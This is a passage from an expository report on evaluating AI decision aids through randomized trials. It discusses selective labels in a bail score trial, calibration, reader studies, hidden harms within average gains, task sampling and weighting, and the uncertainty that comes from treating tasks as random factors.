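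It is harder to tell whether these changes were improvements, because the right decision is unknown in some cases. The researchers can see whether a person the judge released commits a new crime, but if the judge required cash bail, they can't see what the person would have done after an unconditional release. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. It also affects banks, which never learn whether the applicants they refused would have repaid a loan.

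Random assignment solves the problem when comparing the judge's decisions with and without the score. Suppose each half of a trial has 1,000 hearings, and the judge releases 750 people in each. Of those released, 180 commit a new crime when the judge decides without the score, and 170 do when the judge has it. False negatives, meaning releases followed by a new crime, therefore fall from 18% to 17% of hearings.

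Because the assignment is random, each half should contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble if released. If 10 more of them are among those released, 10 fewer must be among those who had to pay bail needlessly. The rate of false positives has therefore fallen by 1 point too, even though nobody knows what it was to begin with. In general,

FP(with) − FP(without) = TN(without) − TN(with)

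where FP is the share of hearings that end in needless cash bail, and TN is the share at which the judge releases someone who then stays out of trouble. In the example, the total error rate falls by 2 points.

In the real trial, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no statistically significant change in false negatives, false positives or total errors, whether the outcome was a missed court date, a new crime or a new violent crime. They describe the estimates as relatively precise.

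The formula alone is harder to assess because no hearing in the trial left the decision to it. When the judge released someone despite a recommendation of cash bail, the outcome shows which of them was right. But when the judge required cash bail despite a recommendation of release, we don't know what would have happened if the person had been released. This second kind of disagreement occurred at 9.4% of hearings without the score. The formula might have been right at all of these hearings or at none, so these hearings alone create an 18.8-point range of possible differences between its error rate and the judge's. Ben-Michael and colleagues narrow the range by combining the two halves of the trial and using the details of each case.

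Even with this uncertainty, the formula alone would clearly have required needless cash bail more often than the judge did. For violent crimes, its total error rate was also clearly higher. For new crimes in general, the data favor the judge if a needless cash bail is considered at least 1.78 times as bad as a release that leads to a new crime. Below that ratio, the data don't show which decides better, and they don't favor the formula at any ratio between 0.01 and 100. Given the same inputs as the formula, Llama 3, a language model from 2024, would also have required needless cash bail more often than the judge. The judge, however, could also use anything that came up at the hearing.

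The score could improve decisions at some hearings and worsen them at others, even with an average effect of zero. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore searched for a rule about when to show it. Under the best rule they found, judges would see the score only when a person had high scores for both missed court dates and new crimes, as well as a warning flag for violence. This rule would lower the error rate by only about 1 percentage point compared with never showing the score.

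These conclusions assume that the arrested person doesn't know whether the judge saw the score, since that knowledge could affect later behavior, and that the score at one hearing doesn't influence decisions at others. The researchers used only first arrests to make the second assumption more plausible, but a judge could still learn the formula's logic over hundreds of hearings and apply it when the score is absent, which would push the measured effect toward zero. The analysis also counts cash bail as correct whenever the person would have offended after release, even if bail would not have prevented the offense. The data are interim and cover about 40% of the cases in the trial.

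### Who gained when guessing ages

Caplin and colleagues randomly assigned people to groups but kept some of the advantages of testing each person with and without the aid. Their 732 participants, US residents recruited online, looked at photographs of 160 people and estimated the probability that each was over 21. An answer above 50% counted as "over 21". The photographs came in eight blocks of 20. A control group of 239 never saw the AI's estimates, while the other 493 participants saw them in four of the blocks. The researchers estimated the aid's effect by comparing the two groups on those four blocks, and used the other four to measure how well each person did without the aid.

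The control group was right 65.5% of the time, and help from the AI raised accuracy by 6.9 percentage points. The AI, an image model from 2018, was more accurate than about 94% of people working alone. About 68% of the people who had its help were less accurate than they would have been if they had always followed it.

Less accurate participants gained more, as one would expect when everyone receives the same advice. Calibration mattered too. A well-calibrated person is right about 75% of the time when 75% confident. Most participants weren't well calibrated: in the blocks where the other group had the AI, people working alone were on average 10.6 points more confident than accurate. The researchers' regression implies these gains for people one standard deviation above or below the mean on each measure:

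| | Well calibrated | Poorly calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Less accurate alone | +9.7 points | +7.0 points |
| More accurate alone | +5.4 points | +2.7 points |

This pattern fits the earlier account of how people gain and lose from advice. People who needed help and knew they needed it gained the most. Overconfident people lost more when the AI was right, probably because they overrode it, and underconfident people lost more when it was wrong.

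The AI also narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker participants. The range covering the middle half of predicted scores shrank from 5.8 points to 3.9, and Caplin and colleagues estimate that it would have shrunk to 2.3 if everyone had been perfectly calibrated. The 2.3 estimate is less certain than the average gain because the researchers randomly assigned access to the AI but not calibration, and well-calibrated people may differ in other ways that help them use advice. The result held when the researchers accounted for scores on a reasoning test. An experiment that trained a random half of the participants in calibration would test whether training makes the aid more useful.

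### Sampling both readers and cases

The standard error of the 6.9-point gain is 0.56 points, but this covers only the uncertainty from the sampling of participants. The photographs were also a sample. The gain might have been larger or smaller with another set on which the AI made different mistakes, and recruiting more participants would not show by how much.

Radiology's standard design for this problem is the multi-reader, multi-case study. Researchers recruit a sample of radiologists, called readers, and collect a sample of scans. In the usual version, every reader interprets every scan twice, once with the aid and once without. The two readings are several weeks apart so that readers forget the scans, and half the readers start with the aid so that practice doesn't favor either condition.

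Ten readers and 200 scans give 4,000 readings, but far fewer than 4,000 independent pieces of evidence. An unusually faint tumor affects all ten readers' readings of that scan, and a reader's distrust of software can affect their readings of all 200 scans. The analysis therefore treats both readers and scans as random factors, meaning samples from larger populations. One part of the uncertainty shrinks only with more readers, and another only with more scans. An analysis that treated the readers as fixed would describe only those ten radiologists, and applying its results to other radiologists could greatly understate the uncertainty.

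Reader studies rarely use scans in their natural proportions. If 5 in every 1,000 people at a screening clinic have cancer, a random sample of 200 scans would contain about one tumor. Researchers therefore add scans with cancer, sometimes until half the sample has cancer. This can reverse an aid's apparent effect on accuracy. Suppose an aid raises the share of cancers that readers catch from 70% to 85% but lowers the share of healthy scans they clear from 90% to 86%. If half the scans in the sample have cancer, accuracy rises from 80% to 85.5%. At the clinic it falls from 89.9% to 86.0%, because almost every scan is healthy.

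An aid can lower accuracy and still be beneficial, since missing a cancer is far worse than recalling a healthy person for another test. Reporting the rates of missed cancers and unnecessary recalls separately lets each clinic weigh them by the share of its patients who have cancer and the harm it assigns to each error. Readers may still behave differently when they expect a tumor in half the scans, and recalculating the results can't correct for that.

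Caplin and colleagues report that, in an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, AI help did not improve radiologists' performance even though the AI was more accurate than about three quarters of the radiologists. The radiologists used the AI's predictions but combined them incorrectly with their own information.

### Harm hidden inside a gain

When the aid raises accuracy on insurance claims from 70% to 80%, some claims that the clerks would have decided correctly may still go wrong because of it. Two quite different patterns fit the same averages. For every 100 claims:

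| What happens to the claim | No harm | Most harm |
|---|---|---|
| Right with or without the aid | 70 | 50 |
| Wrong without the aid, right with it | 10 | 30 |
| Right without the aid, wrong with it | 0 | 20 |
| Wrong with or without the aid | 20 | 0 |

Both columns give 70 right decisions without the aid and 80 with it. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, shows that even a perfectly randomized trial of unlimited size generally cannot tell such patterns apart, because nobody sees the same decision both with and without the treatment. If p₀ is accuracy without the aid and p₁ is accuracy with it, the share of cases that the aid turns from right to wrong lies between

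max(0, p₀ − p₁) and min(p₀, 1 − p₁)

For claims, this gives a range of 0 to 20%. The upper limit is 20% because only 20% of claims are decided wrongly with the aid. For forged invoices, where accuracy falls from 80% to 65%, the aid turns between 15% and 35% of decisions from right to wrong.

Details about the cases can narrow the range. Suppose that a third of the claims are handwritten, and that the aid raises accuracy on these from 20% to 60% but lowers accuracy on typed claims from 95% to 90%. Overall accuracy still rises from 70% to 80%. The formula shows that the aid spoils between 0% and 20% of handwritten claims and between 5% and 10% of typed ones, or between 3.3% and 13.3% of all claims. The evaluators now know that the aid does some harm, and that at least some of it is among the typed claims. Kallus proves that this method gives the tightest possible limits for the details in the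 data.

Another approach is to record each clerk's decision before showing the advice, as in the résumé experiment by Chen and colleagues, and count how often people switch from a right decision to a wrong one. This measures harmful switches directly, but committing to an answer first may change how people use the advice. A clerk who would have glanced at the claim and accepted the AI's answer now has to think the claim through. The study then measures the effect of showing advice after a first decision, which is what the office needs to know only if it will use the aid that way.

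Whether spoiled decisions matter separately from the average depends on the task. If every error costs an office the same amount, 10 corrections with no new errors are as good for the office as 30 corrections with 20 new errors. The difference matters more to claimants, because in the second case 20 of them lose a correct decision while 30 others gain one. It also matters to the office if the new errors fall on large claims or on one group of customers.

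### Varying how well the AI performs

In Joint Activity Testing, evaluators look for harm by choosing cases on which the AI performs well, moderately and badly, and measuring how people do on each. A random sample may contain very few serious AI errors, which leaves little evidence about what people do when one occurs. Morey and Rayo's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* describes the aim as evaluating people and machine together as the challenge to them increases, so that evaluators can anticipate situations they did not test.

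The researchers describe their study of 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). Most of the students were undergraduates, according to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings*. Each person reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases and rated their concern about the patient from 1 to 10. They worked with no AI, with a predicted probability that the patient would need emergency attention, with AI notes highlighting relevant data, or with both.

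Participants performed well if they were more concerned about patients who had an emergency and less concerned about those who did not. When the predictions were most accurate, participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI. When the predictions were most misleading, they did 96% to 120% worse. These percentages are the change in concern divided by the gap between people's ratings of the two kinds of patient without AI. If people normally rated their concern at 8 for emergencies and 4 for other patients, a 100% loss would mean that a misleading prediction lowered their concern about an emergency from 8 to 4, the same as for a patient who was not in danger.

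Adding the notes to the predictions made no significant difference, and the notes alone had a similar but weaker effect. People on their own easily handled some cases that the algorithm had trouble with, so the two seemed likely to complement each other. But participants misjudged those same cases when they saw a misleading prediction. According to AI Frontiers, they did not reliably recognize when the predictions were right or wrong.

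These figures don't give the aid's average effect on a ward, because the researchers chose the ten cases to cover a range of AI performance. The average depends on how often the AI's predictions are misleading in practice. As a rough illustration, if every prediction were either very good or very misleading, with effects at the midpoints of the two ranges (a gain of 60% and a loss of 108%), the aid would improve average performance as long as fewer than about 36% of its predictions were misleading. If 5% were misleading, the average gain would be about 52%, but the nurses would still misjudge most of the patients in that 5%. Real predictions also fall between the extremes, so a proper estimate would need the effect at each level of AI performance and how often each level occurs.

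The study had many participants but only ten cases, so some of the effect attributed to misleading predictions could come from peculiarities of those patients. Twelve licensed nurses are also too few to show whether experience protects people from bad advice. Still, the difference in results between good and bad predictions is large, and an average over the ten cases would have hidden it.

### What a result on one task supports

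Suppose a well-run trial finds that the aid raises accuracy on insurance claims by 10 points. The office can conclude that the aid improves decisions on average compared with the tools the clerks had before. This conclusion applies to this version of the aid, used in the same way by similar clerks on a similar mix of claims. Whether the office should deploy the aid also depends on what errors cost and how else it could handle the claims.

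The trial doesn't show that the aid helps every clerk or that it never turns a correct decision into a wrong one. It also doesn't show that the next version will do as well, since an update could make the AI more accurate overall but introduce mistakes that clerks find harder to spot. A trial of a few weeks provides little evidence about clerks who have used the aid for a year. The trial also provides no direct evidence about other tasks. The office could test 100,000 claims and measure the gain almost exactly, but still not know that the aid lowers accuracy on forged invoices by 15 points.

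Within the same task, the result can sometimes carry over to a new mix of cases. If the evaluators know that the aid adds 40 points on handwritten claims and subtracts 5 on typed ones, they can recalculate the average for any mix, assuming that clerks treat each kind of claim as they did in the trial. With a third of claims handwritten, the average is +10 points. If customers move online and the handwritten share falls to a tenth, the average for the same aid and clerks becomes 0.10 × 40 − 0.90 × 5 = −0.5 points.

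## Choosing tasks to represent a range

An office that wants to know whether an aid improves decisions across all its work has to test several tasks, and the average it finds will depend on which ones it tests. Random assignment makes the comparison between aided and unaided decisions fair on every task in the study, but it doesn't make those tasks typical of the office's other work.

### What to settle before the test

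Before collecting any data, evaluators who want to estimate an average effect need to specify:

- The task population, such as every recurring decision for which the office's clerks could use the aid.
- A list of the tasks in that population, which survey statisticians call a sampling frame.
- A rule for drawing tasks from the list.
- The task weights.

If evaluators don't settle all of these choices before they see the results, they can adjust the average afterward. Someone who has seen the aid lower accuracy on forged invoices might decide that fraud checks were never part of its purpose. The decisions people made would be the same, but dropping that task would raise the office's average from +3 to +7.5 points.

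### Random, stratified and hand-picked sets

Suppose the office makes 200 kinds of clerical decision. Forty are fraud checks, and the aid lowers accuracy by 15 points on each. It raises accuracy by 7.5 points on each of the other 160. With every task weighted equally, the average effect is 0.2 × (−15) + 0.8 × 7.5 = +3 points. The evaluators know none of these effects and can test only ten tasks.

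If they draw the ten at random, their estimate will be right on average across draws, but a single draw can mislead them. It has a 10% chance of containing no fraud checks, which would give an estimate of +7.5, and about a 12% chance of containing four or more, which would give −1.5 or less. Testing more tasks would make such errors rarer.

In stratified sampling, the evaluators divide the list into groups, called strata, and draw at random within each. If they always draw two fraud checks and eight other tasks, the estimate in this example is always +3. Real effects also vary within groups, so some error would remain, but the mix of groups would no longer add to it.

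The evaluators could also draw five tasks from each group to learn more about fraud checks. They would then have to weight each group's average by the group's share of the full list, because the plain average of the ten results, −3.75, would give fraud checks too much weight. Stratifying improves the estimate only if the groups differ in how much the aid helps, so grouping tasks by the first letter of their names would not improve it.

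| How evaluators choose tasks | What the average describes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| At random from the list | Every task on the list | A small sample may miss an important kind of task |
| At random within strata | Every task on the list, and each stratum with enough tasks | Evaluators must classify every task beforehand |
| By hand | The chosen tasks | Any wider conclusion depends on an argument that other tasks are similar |

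A hand-picked set is enough when the office cares only about the tasks in it. One well-measured loss in that set, such as on forged invoices, can also disprove the claim that the aid helps on every task. But five gains on hand-picked tasks don't show that the aid helps on average across the other 195, because the person who picked them may have had a good idea of where it would work.

### Brunswik's representative design

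In the 1940s and 1950s, the psychologist Egon Brunswik argued that experimenters tested many people on only a few artificial problems, then drew conclusions about how people perceive or judge things in general. He proposed representative design, in which researchers also sample situations from the ones people meet in life. In a study published in 1944, a researcher interrupted a student at irregular moments during her daily life and asked her to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at. Her estimates were close to the true sizes, even though distant objects cast much smaller images on the eye.

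Brunswik also objected to the usual practice of varying each feature of a situation independently. In life, features tend to occur together, and people learn to rely on this. Suppose forged invoices usually combine a new bank account with an urgent request for payment. An experimenter who mixes these two features at random will produce many invoices that clerks would rarely see at work. Clerks who have learned the usual pattern may then do worse in the experiment than on the job, and so may an AI that learned it from past invoices.

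A representative sample makes causes harder to separate. If new bank accounts and urgent requests nearly always appear together, a study of real invoices can't show which of them clerks respond to. Lai and colleagues point out that artificial tasks, such as choosing medicine for aliens, are easy for anyone to attempt and let researchers control confounding factors, but the results may not hold in real applications.

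### The difficulty of listing every task

Drawing tasks at random requires a list of them, and there is no natural way to decide where one task ends and the next begins. Suppose the office divides forged invoices into domestic and foreign ones, and the aid lowers accuracy by 15 points on both. If the office counts its six tasks equally, the average effect is now 0 instead of +3, although only the list has changed. Weighting tasks by how often they occur avoids this problem, since the two new tasks would share the weight of the old one.

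Lists of tasks also tend to be incomplete. An office's software may record every claim but not a clerk's decisions about which complaints need a manager's attention. If the aid affects unrecorded decisions differently, even a random sample of the records will give a biased estimate of its average effect.

An office could test the aid on individual decisions drawn at random from its records instead of listing tasks. Each task would then appear about as often as it does at work. However, the sample could miss rare tasks with high stakes. If forged-invoice checks make up 2% of decisions, a random sample of 50 decisions has a 36% chance of containing none.

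### Sorting tasks by their features

A good classification of tasks would help evaluators form strata and judge which untested tasks resemble the tested ones. Lai and colleagues group the tasks in earlier experiments by domain, such as medicine, finance and education. They also describe four features that apply across domains: how risky the decision is, how much expertise it requires, how subjective it is, and whether the AI imitates a human ability or finds patterns that people don't know.

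Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju (2023), in *A Missing Piece in the Puzzle*, tried to measure the complexity of the tasks in 127 papers published between 2019 and 2022. They adapted three measures from the organizational researcher Robert Wood. Component complexity is the number of separate pieces of information a person has to consider. Predicting whether a defendant will reoffend from seven facts and an AI's prediction has a component complexity of 8, and the average across the papers was 6.9. Coordinative complexity is the number of steps, and dynamic complexity is how much the information or the steps change along the way.

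These scores are an imperfect basis for strata. Salimzadeh and colleagues count each case as a step, so an experiment with 50 bail decisions scores higher than one with 10 of the same kind. They also count the AI's prediction and explanations as information, so a new version of the aid can change a task's score. An office that wanted to sort its tasks before testing an aid would have to score a single case of each task, without the aid.

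Tasks with the same complexity score can also differ in their stakes and the expertise they require. Salimzadeh and colleagues found equal component complexity in a clinical decision about children and a question about the nutrients in a meal, although the clinical decision requires expertise and has much higher stakes. Among the tasks with low component complexity, more than 93% had low stakes and required no special knowledge. If an aid helped more on the complex tasks in these papers, it would be hard to tell whether complexity, stakes or expertise was responsible.

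An experiment can separate such features by varying them on purpose. Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2024), in *When in Doubt!*, asked 128 pairs of people to choose the best of ten travel routes. Pairs considered either four or eight factors. Some saw exact values for factors such as traffic, while others saw only ranges or probabilities. Each person chose alone and then discussed the choice with their partner. The pair then saw a suggestion from an AI that was right two times out of three, and agreed on a final answer.

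| Version of the task | Individuals at the start | Pairs at the end | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four factors | 76% | 79% | +3 points |
| Eight factors | 55% | 62% | +7 points |
| Exact values | 87% | 91% | +4 points |
| Ranges or probabilities | 45% | 51% | +6 points |

Uncertainty lowered people's initial accuracy by 42 points, but gains did not differ significantly between the certain and uncertain versions of the task. Complexity lowered initial accuracy by only 21 points, yet the difference in gains between the simple and complex versions was significant. Evaluators forming strata should therefore look for features that predict how much an aid helps, which may not be the ones that make a task hard. This evidence is limited because every pair both talked and saw the AI's advice, so some of the gain may have come from the conversation. Complexity may have made the conversation more useful,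 rather than the advice.

### Tasks that are easy to score

Researchers often choose tasks for convenience. Salimzadeh and colleagues mention one team that picked its task because the field had many datasets and another that picked its task because earlier studies had used it. Lai and colleagues describe a popular task in which people guess whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The threshold comes from a widely used dataset, and Lai and colleagues call it outdated and somewhat arbitrary.

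Choosing tasks because they are easy to score can bias the average. In the office, the right answers for insurance claims, cost estimates and forged invoices eventually become known, but an expert has to judge decisions about contract clauses and support tickets. If the evaluators tested only the first three, the average effect would be (10 + 5 − 15) / 3 = 0 instead of +3. The bias could also favor the aid. Tasks with many recorded answers are the easiest to train an AI on, so a set of easily scored tasks may include too many of the tasks the AI does best.

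Scoring methods that are easy to apply can also miss part of a task. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) mention preliminary tests in which AI agents worked on software projects without human help. The agents often got the main function of the code right, but they typically left out documentation or important tests, or broke the project's style rules. An automatic check of whether the code ran correctly would have missed these failures.

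### Tasks on which the aid has practiced

Becker and colleagues also discuss an earlier experiment, which found a 56% speedup with AI when programmers wrote a very basic web server that had to pass a set of automatic tests. They object that little real software work resembles this task, while a large amount of AI training data probably does. The result may therefore be a poor guide to how much AI helps with unfamiliar code.

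The same problem arises when a supplier adjusts an aid until it performs well on a few demonstration tasks. The gains on those tasks may be real, but they will probably be larger than on tasks the supplier never tried. Evaluators can avoid this bias by drawing the test tasks after the supplier has finished the aid. If the office will also use the aid for the demonstration tasks, evaluators can put those tasks in a separate stratum, with a weight equal to their share of the office's work.

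### Predicting the AI instead of deciding

Some studies replace the decision with a proxy task, in which people predict the AI's output. This is meant to show whether they understand the AI, on the assumption that people who understand it will also use it well. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested this assumption with photographs of meals and a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time.

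In the proxy experiment, 183 people saw each meal's true fat content and an explanation from the AI, then predicted whether the AI would classify the fat content as above a certain level. In the other experiment, 102 people decided for themselves whether the fat content was above that level. Some worked alone, some saw only the AI's recommendation, and 65 also saw an explanation. The explanations either showed four meals that the AI classed as similar or listed the main ingredients it had recognized.

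People who predicted the AI's answers preferred the similar meals, by 62% to 38%, while people who made the decisions preferred the ingredient lists, by 63% to 37%. The proxy task also did not show an important difference in accuracy. People predicted the AI's answers correctly 64% of the time with either kind of explanation. But when the AI was wrong, people making decisions were right 63% of the time with the similar meals and 48% with the ingredient lists. When the AI was right, they did about equally well with both.

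Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the two tasks direct people's attention differently. Someone predicting the AI's answer must study its explanation, while someone judging a meal can skip it and accept the recommendation. When the researchers had 11 other people make the decisions while thinking aloud, 8 preferred the similar meals, as in the proxy experiment. Talking through each decision may have made them pay more attention to the explanations.

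These results come from one topic and a simulated AI, although Buçinca and colleagues obtained the same main findings when they repeated both experiments. A more basic reason to leave proxy tasks out of an average is that they have no fixed-task effect. The task of predicting an AI's answer has no version without the AI, so there is no unaided performance to compare with. The proxy task therefore could not have measured the gain in the experiment with real decisions, where accuracy was 46% for people working alone and 72% for people who saw recommendations.

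Salimzadeh and colleagues give the share of reviewed studies that used proxy tasks as 14% in their results section and 25% in their discussion.

### When participants choose the tasks

Letting people bring their own work avoids artificial tasks, but it gives them control over the sample. In the main experiment by Becker and colleagues, 16 experienced programmers listed real jobs, called issues, from open-source projects they knew well. Most were bug reports, requested features or similar work, and they took two hours on average. For each issue, the researchers chose at random, with equal odds, whether the programmer could use AI. The programmers completed 246 issues, which took 19% longer when AI was allowed. They had expected AI to cut the time by 24%.

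The programmers described each issue before the coin flip, so the comparison was fair for the issues they submitted, but those issues did not cover all of their work. The researchers asked for issues that would take no more than two hours, or for longer ones broken into parts, and the programmers called the resulting issues standard but fairly short. The trial also left out work other than programming. It measured time, not decision quality, so it illustrates how people select tasks but is not evidence about whether AI improves decisions.

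METR (2026), Becker's AI evaluation organization, began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025. It included 57 programmers, 10 of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took an estimated 18% less time for the returning programmers and 4% less for the new ones, but both results were compatible with no effect. METR considers the estimates unreliable, largely because of which programmers and tasks ended up in the trial.

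When METR surveyed the programmers, between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One described avoiding issues that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Suppose a programmer has one such issue and ten others that take 2 hours each with or without AI. AI would cut the total time from 40 hours to 22, a saving of 45%. If the programmer withholds the long issue, the trial will show no saving.

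METR concludes that its estimates probably understate how much time AI saved these programmers. This seems likely, but people withhold tasks according to how much they expect AI to help, and the first trial showed that their expectations can be badly wrong. If AI would have saved no more time on the withheld tasks than on the others, leaving them out would not lower the estimated average. The trial has no measurements of the withheld tasks, so it can't show whether this was the case.

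Other problems arose after the tasks entered the trial. Some programmers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they mostly gave up on the longest ones, unaided work would look faster than it was. Some programmers also said that they attempted different kinds of tasks when they had AI agents. If so, the aid changes the task population, and a list of the work people did before they had it will miss some of its uses.

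Many people also did not want to take part if it meant doing half their work without AI. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made both kinds of selection worse. It is considering shorter, more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay, and experiments that give everyone the same tasks. Another option is to have each programmer use AI for everything or for nothing. Programmers would then have less reason to hold back particular tasks, but those who dislike working without AI would be even more likely to stay away.

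An office could draw tasks from its own records instead of letting its clerks choose them. That would have been difficult with the programmers, because about half of the issues in the first trial were not on the projects' official lists. When participants have to supply the tasks, evaluators can ask them to list all their upcoming work, then draw from that list. Evaluators can also record which tasks participants refuse, so that they can report how much of the task population is missing.

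### What authors should report

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that researchers state which people, tasks, settings and AI systems their findings apply to, when readers should not extend those findings, and what further evidence a broader claim would need. Researchers should also distinguish the target population from the sample they studied. Before collecting data, they should write down their assumptions about the task, ways the study might fail, including a mismatch between the task and the tool, and any comparisons they plan to make between kinds of tasks.

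The guidelines include a template for reporting a result. For the office, it might read: "Among clerks with at least six months' experience, access to the aid raised accuracy on insurance claims by 10 points, compared with the usual tools, over four weeks; applying this result to other tasks requires additional evidence." A full report would also give the range of uncertainty. The guidelines warn against generalizing from a narrow set of tasks, for example from easy coding exercises to software engineering. They also call on authors to disclose support from AI companies, partly because such support could influence which tasks the authors select.

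The guidelines cover people in more detail than tasks. Authors should define the group of people they studied, justify that choice, report who was eligible, and compare the sample with the target population. None of the 33 guidelines requires a list of tasks, a rule for drawing them, or task weights. A study of a single task doesn't need these, but when a study reports an average, readers need them to know what was averaged. The office could provide them in two sentences: "We drew five fraud checks and five other tasks at random from the 200 kinds of decision on the office's list. The average counts each of the 200 equally."

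## Measuring uncertainty about an average across tasks

The aid in the invented office raised accuracy by an average of 3 points across five tasks. That average would have been slightly different with other clerks and might have been very different with five other tasks. An evaluator who reports a margin of error has to decide whether it should cover new tasks as well as new clerks, because covering both can make the margin several times wider.

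### The fixed-effect fallacy

Suppose researchers find that one brain region reacts more to three nouns, including "chair" and "tree", than to three verbs, including "run" and "speak". Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017) point out in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* that most researchers would rather report this as a difference between nouns and verbs in general. The general claim is more interesting but needs more evidence, because other nouns and verbs might have given a different result.

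The psycholinguist Edmund Coleman raised this problem in 1964, and Herbert Clark made it widely known in 1973 as the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". Baguley's *stimuli as fixed effect fallacy* (2012) explains that standard analyses in psychology treat the people in an experiment as a sample from a larger population, but treat the materials as the only ones of interest. The fallacy is to calculate uncertainty this way and then generalize beyond the tested materials.

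Researchers kept making the error long after Clark's warning. In *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012) argue that social psychologists seldom allow for differences between the photographs or words they use to represent a category. They recommend mixed models, which estimate variation between people and between materials at the same time. Westfall and colleagues later reviewed 100 brain-imaging experiments and judged that 63 should have allowed for differences between materials. They knew of no earlier imaging experiment that had treated both people and materials as random factors.

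People who test AI systems face the same choice. NIST's *New Report*, which the US standards agency published in February 2026, distinguishes an AI's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The margin of error is larger for the wider population, so a difference between two AIs can be statistically significant for the benchmark questions but not for the wider population.

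### Where the uncertainty comes from

Suppose 200 clerks each do all five office tasks, deciding some cases of each with the aid and some without. The difference between a clerk's aided and unaided accuracy on one task is a measured effect, so the study produces 1,000 of them. Each is a sum of four parts:

measured effect = overall average + person's deviation + task's deviation + the rest

A clerk who uses advice well gains more than average on every task, and a task that suits the aid gives every clerk a larger gain than average. The remaining variation in gains includes anything peculiar to one clerk on one task and luck in which cases that clerk got.

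The mean of n independent quantities, each with variance V, has variance V/n. The study's average combines the deviations of p people, the deviations of q tasks, and pq values of the rest. If these are all independent of one another, their variances add up:

variance of the average = V_P/p + V_T/q + V_E/(pq)

Here V_P is the variance between people, V_T is the variance between tasks, and V_E is the remaining variance. The standard error is the square root of the total. Recruiting more people does not reduce V_T/q, because everyone does the same tasks. If the five tasks suit the aid unusually well, they do for all 200 clerks.

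If the office cares only about the five tested tasks, the V_T/q term drops out. A repeat of the study would use the same tasks, so differences between tasks could not change the average from one study to the next.

Suppose the standard deviations are 6 points between people, 10 between tasks and 40 for the remaining variation. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 40 points if each clerk decided only two or three cases of a task with the aid and the same number without it.

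| Source of variation | Variance | Averaged over | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 6² = 36 | 200 people | 0.18 |
| Tasks | 10² = 100 | 5 tasks | 20.00 |
| The rest | 40² = 1,600 | 1,000 combinations | 1.60 |

The standard error of the +3-point average is √(0.18 + 1.60), or about 1.3 points, for the five tested tasks and √21.78, or about 4.7 points, for the task population. A 95% interval for the five tested tasks runs from about 0.4 to 5.6 points. This result is fairly good evidence that the aid helps on average across those tasks, but weak evidence about clerical work in general.

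Some task populations are small enough for the office to test a large part of them. If the population has N tasks and the office draws q of them at random, the task term becomes V_T/q × (1 − q/N). When the office tests 5 of 200 tasks, the factor (1 − q/N) barely changes the standard error, which is still about 4.6 points. Testing all 200 would make the task term zero, because no untested tasks would remain.

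### Using the same tasks with and without the aid

Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, derive formulas of this kind for 15 study designs. The same three terms appear when each clerk does a given task either with the aid or without it, but not both, as long as other clerks do that task the other way. If evaluators used one set of tasks with the aid and another set without it, differences in the difficulty of the tasks would add to the uncertainty.

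In the extreme case, each condition has only one example. *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation* (Wells and Windschitl, 1999) describes studies that compared jurors' judgments of child and adult witnesses, often by showing them one child and one adult reading the same script. Some of these studies found the child more credible, and others the adult. When researchers used 14 eight-year-olds, 14 twelve-year-olds and 14 adults, the differences within each age group were much larger than the differences between the groups. The earlier studies had mostly compared two individuals. Wells and Windschitl say that such a study has a functional sample size of 1, however many people take part.

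Using the same tasks with and without the aid avoids this problem when measuring the aid's effect, but not when comparing its effect across kinds of task. The office measured +10 points on insurance claims and −15 on forged invoices. It can't conclude that the aid helps with insurance work and harms fraud detection, because it tested only one task of each kind.

### Calculating the margin from a few tasks

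In practice, evaluators have to estimate the between-task variance from their data. The five measured effects in the office are +10, +10, +5, +5 and −15, and their sample variance is 107.5. Part of that variance is noise. Each task's effect is an average over 200 clerks, so noise adds about 1,600/200 = 8. Subtracting this leaves a between-task variance of 99.5, or a standard deviation of about 10 points. Differences between clerks don't affect this calculation, because the same clerks did every task.

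Effects from five tasks give only a rough estimate of the variance across tasks. If the office had left out forged invoices, the variance of the other four effects would have been 8.3, almost exactly what noise alone would produce. The evaluators would then have concluded that the aid helps about equally on every task.

The t distribution allows for this extra uncertainty by widening the interval. A 95% interval extends about 2 standard errors on either side of the average when there are many tasks, but about 2.8 when there are five. The interval for the task population therefore runs from about −10 to +16 points, rather than the −6 to +12 that a multiplier of 2 would give. The multiplier has to be approximated because the standard error combines several variances, each estimated from a different number of people or tasks. Judd and colleagues use Satterthwaite's approximation.

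Evaluators can approximate this answer without a mixed model by averaging the clerks' results on each task, then treating the five task effects as a simple sample. The standard error is then √(107.5/5) = 4.6 points. This method leaves out V_P/p, which hardly matters with 200 clerks but would matter with ten.

For many years, psycholinguists ran two tests, one on averages for each person and one on averages for each word, and took a result as general if both were significant. Baguley, following Clark, explains that this is not enough because each test averages away some of the variation that the other measures. Clark's solution, a statistic called min F′, in effect adds the two squared standard errors. In the office, the standard error is 1.3 points from the test on people and 4.6 from the test on tasks, and the combined standard error is 4.8. This is slightly too high because the remaining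 variation enters both tests, so min F′ counts it twice.

The combined test can also be non-significant when both separate tests are significant. If the average effect were 2.3 times its standard error in each separate test, both would pass the usual threshold of about 2. In the combined test, the ratio would be only about 1.6, which is below the threshold.

### More people cannot make up for too few tasks

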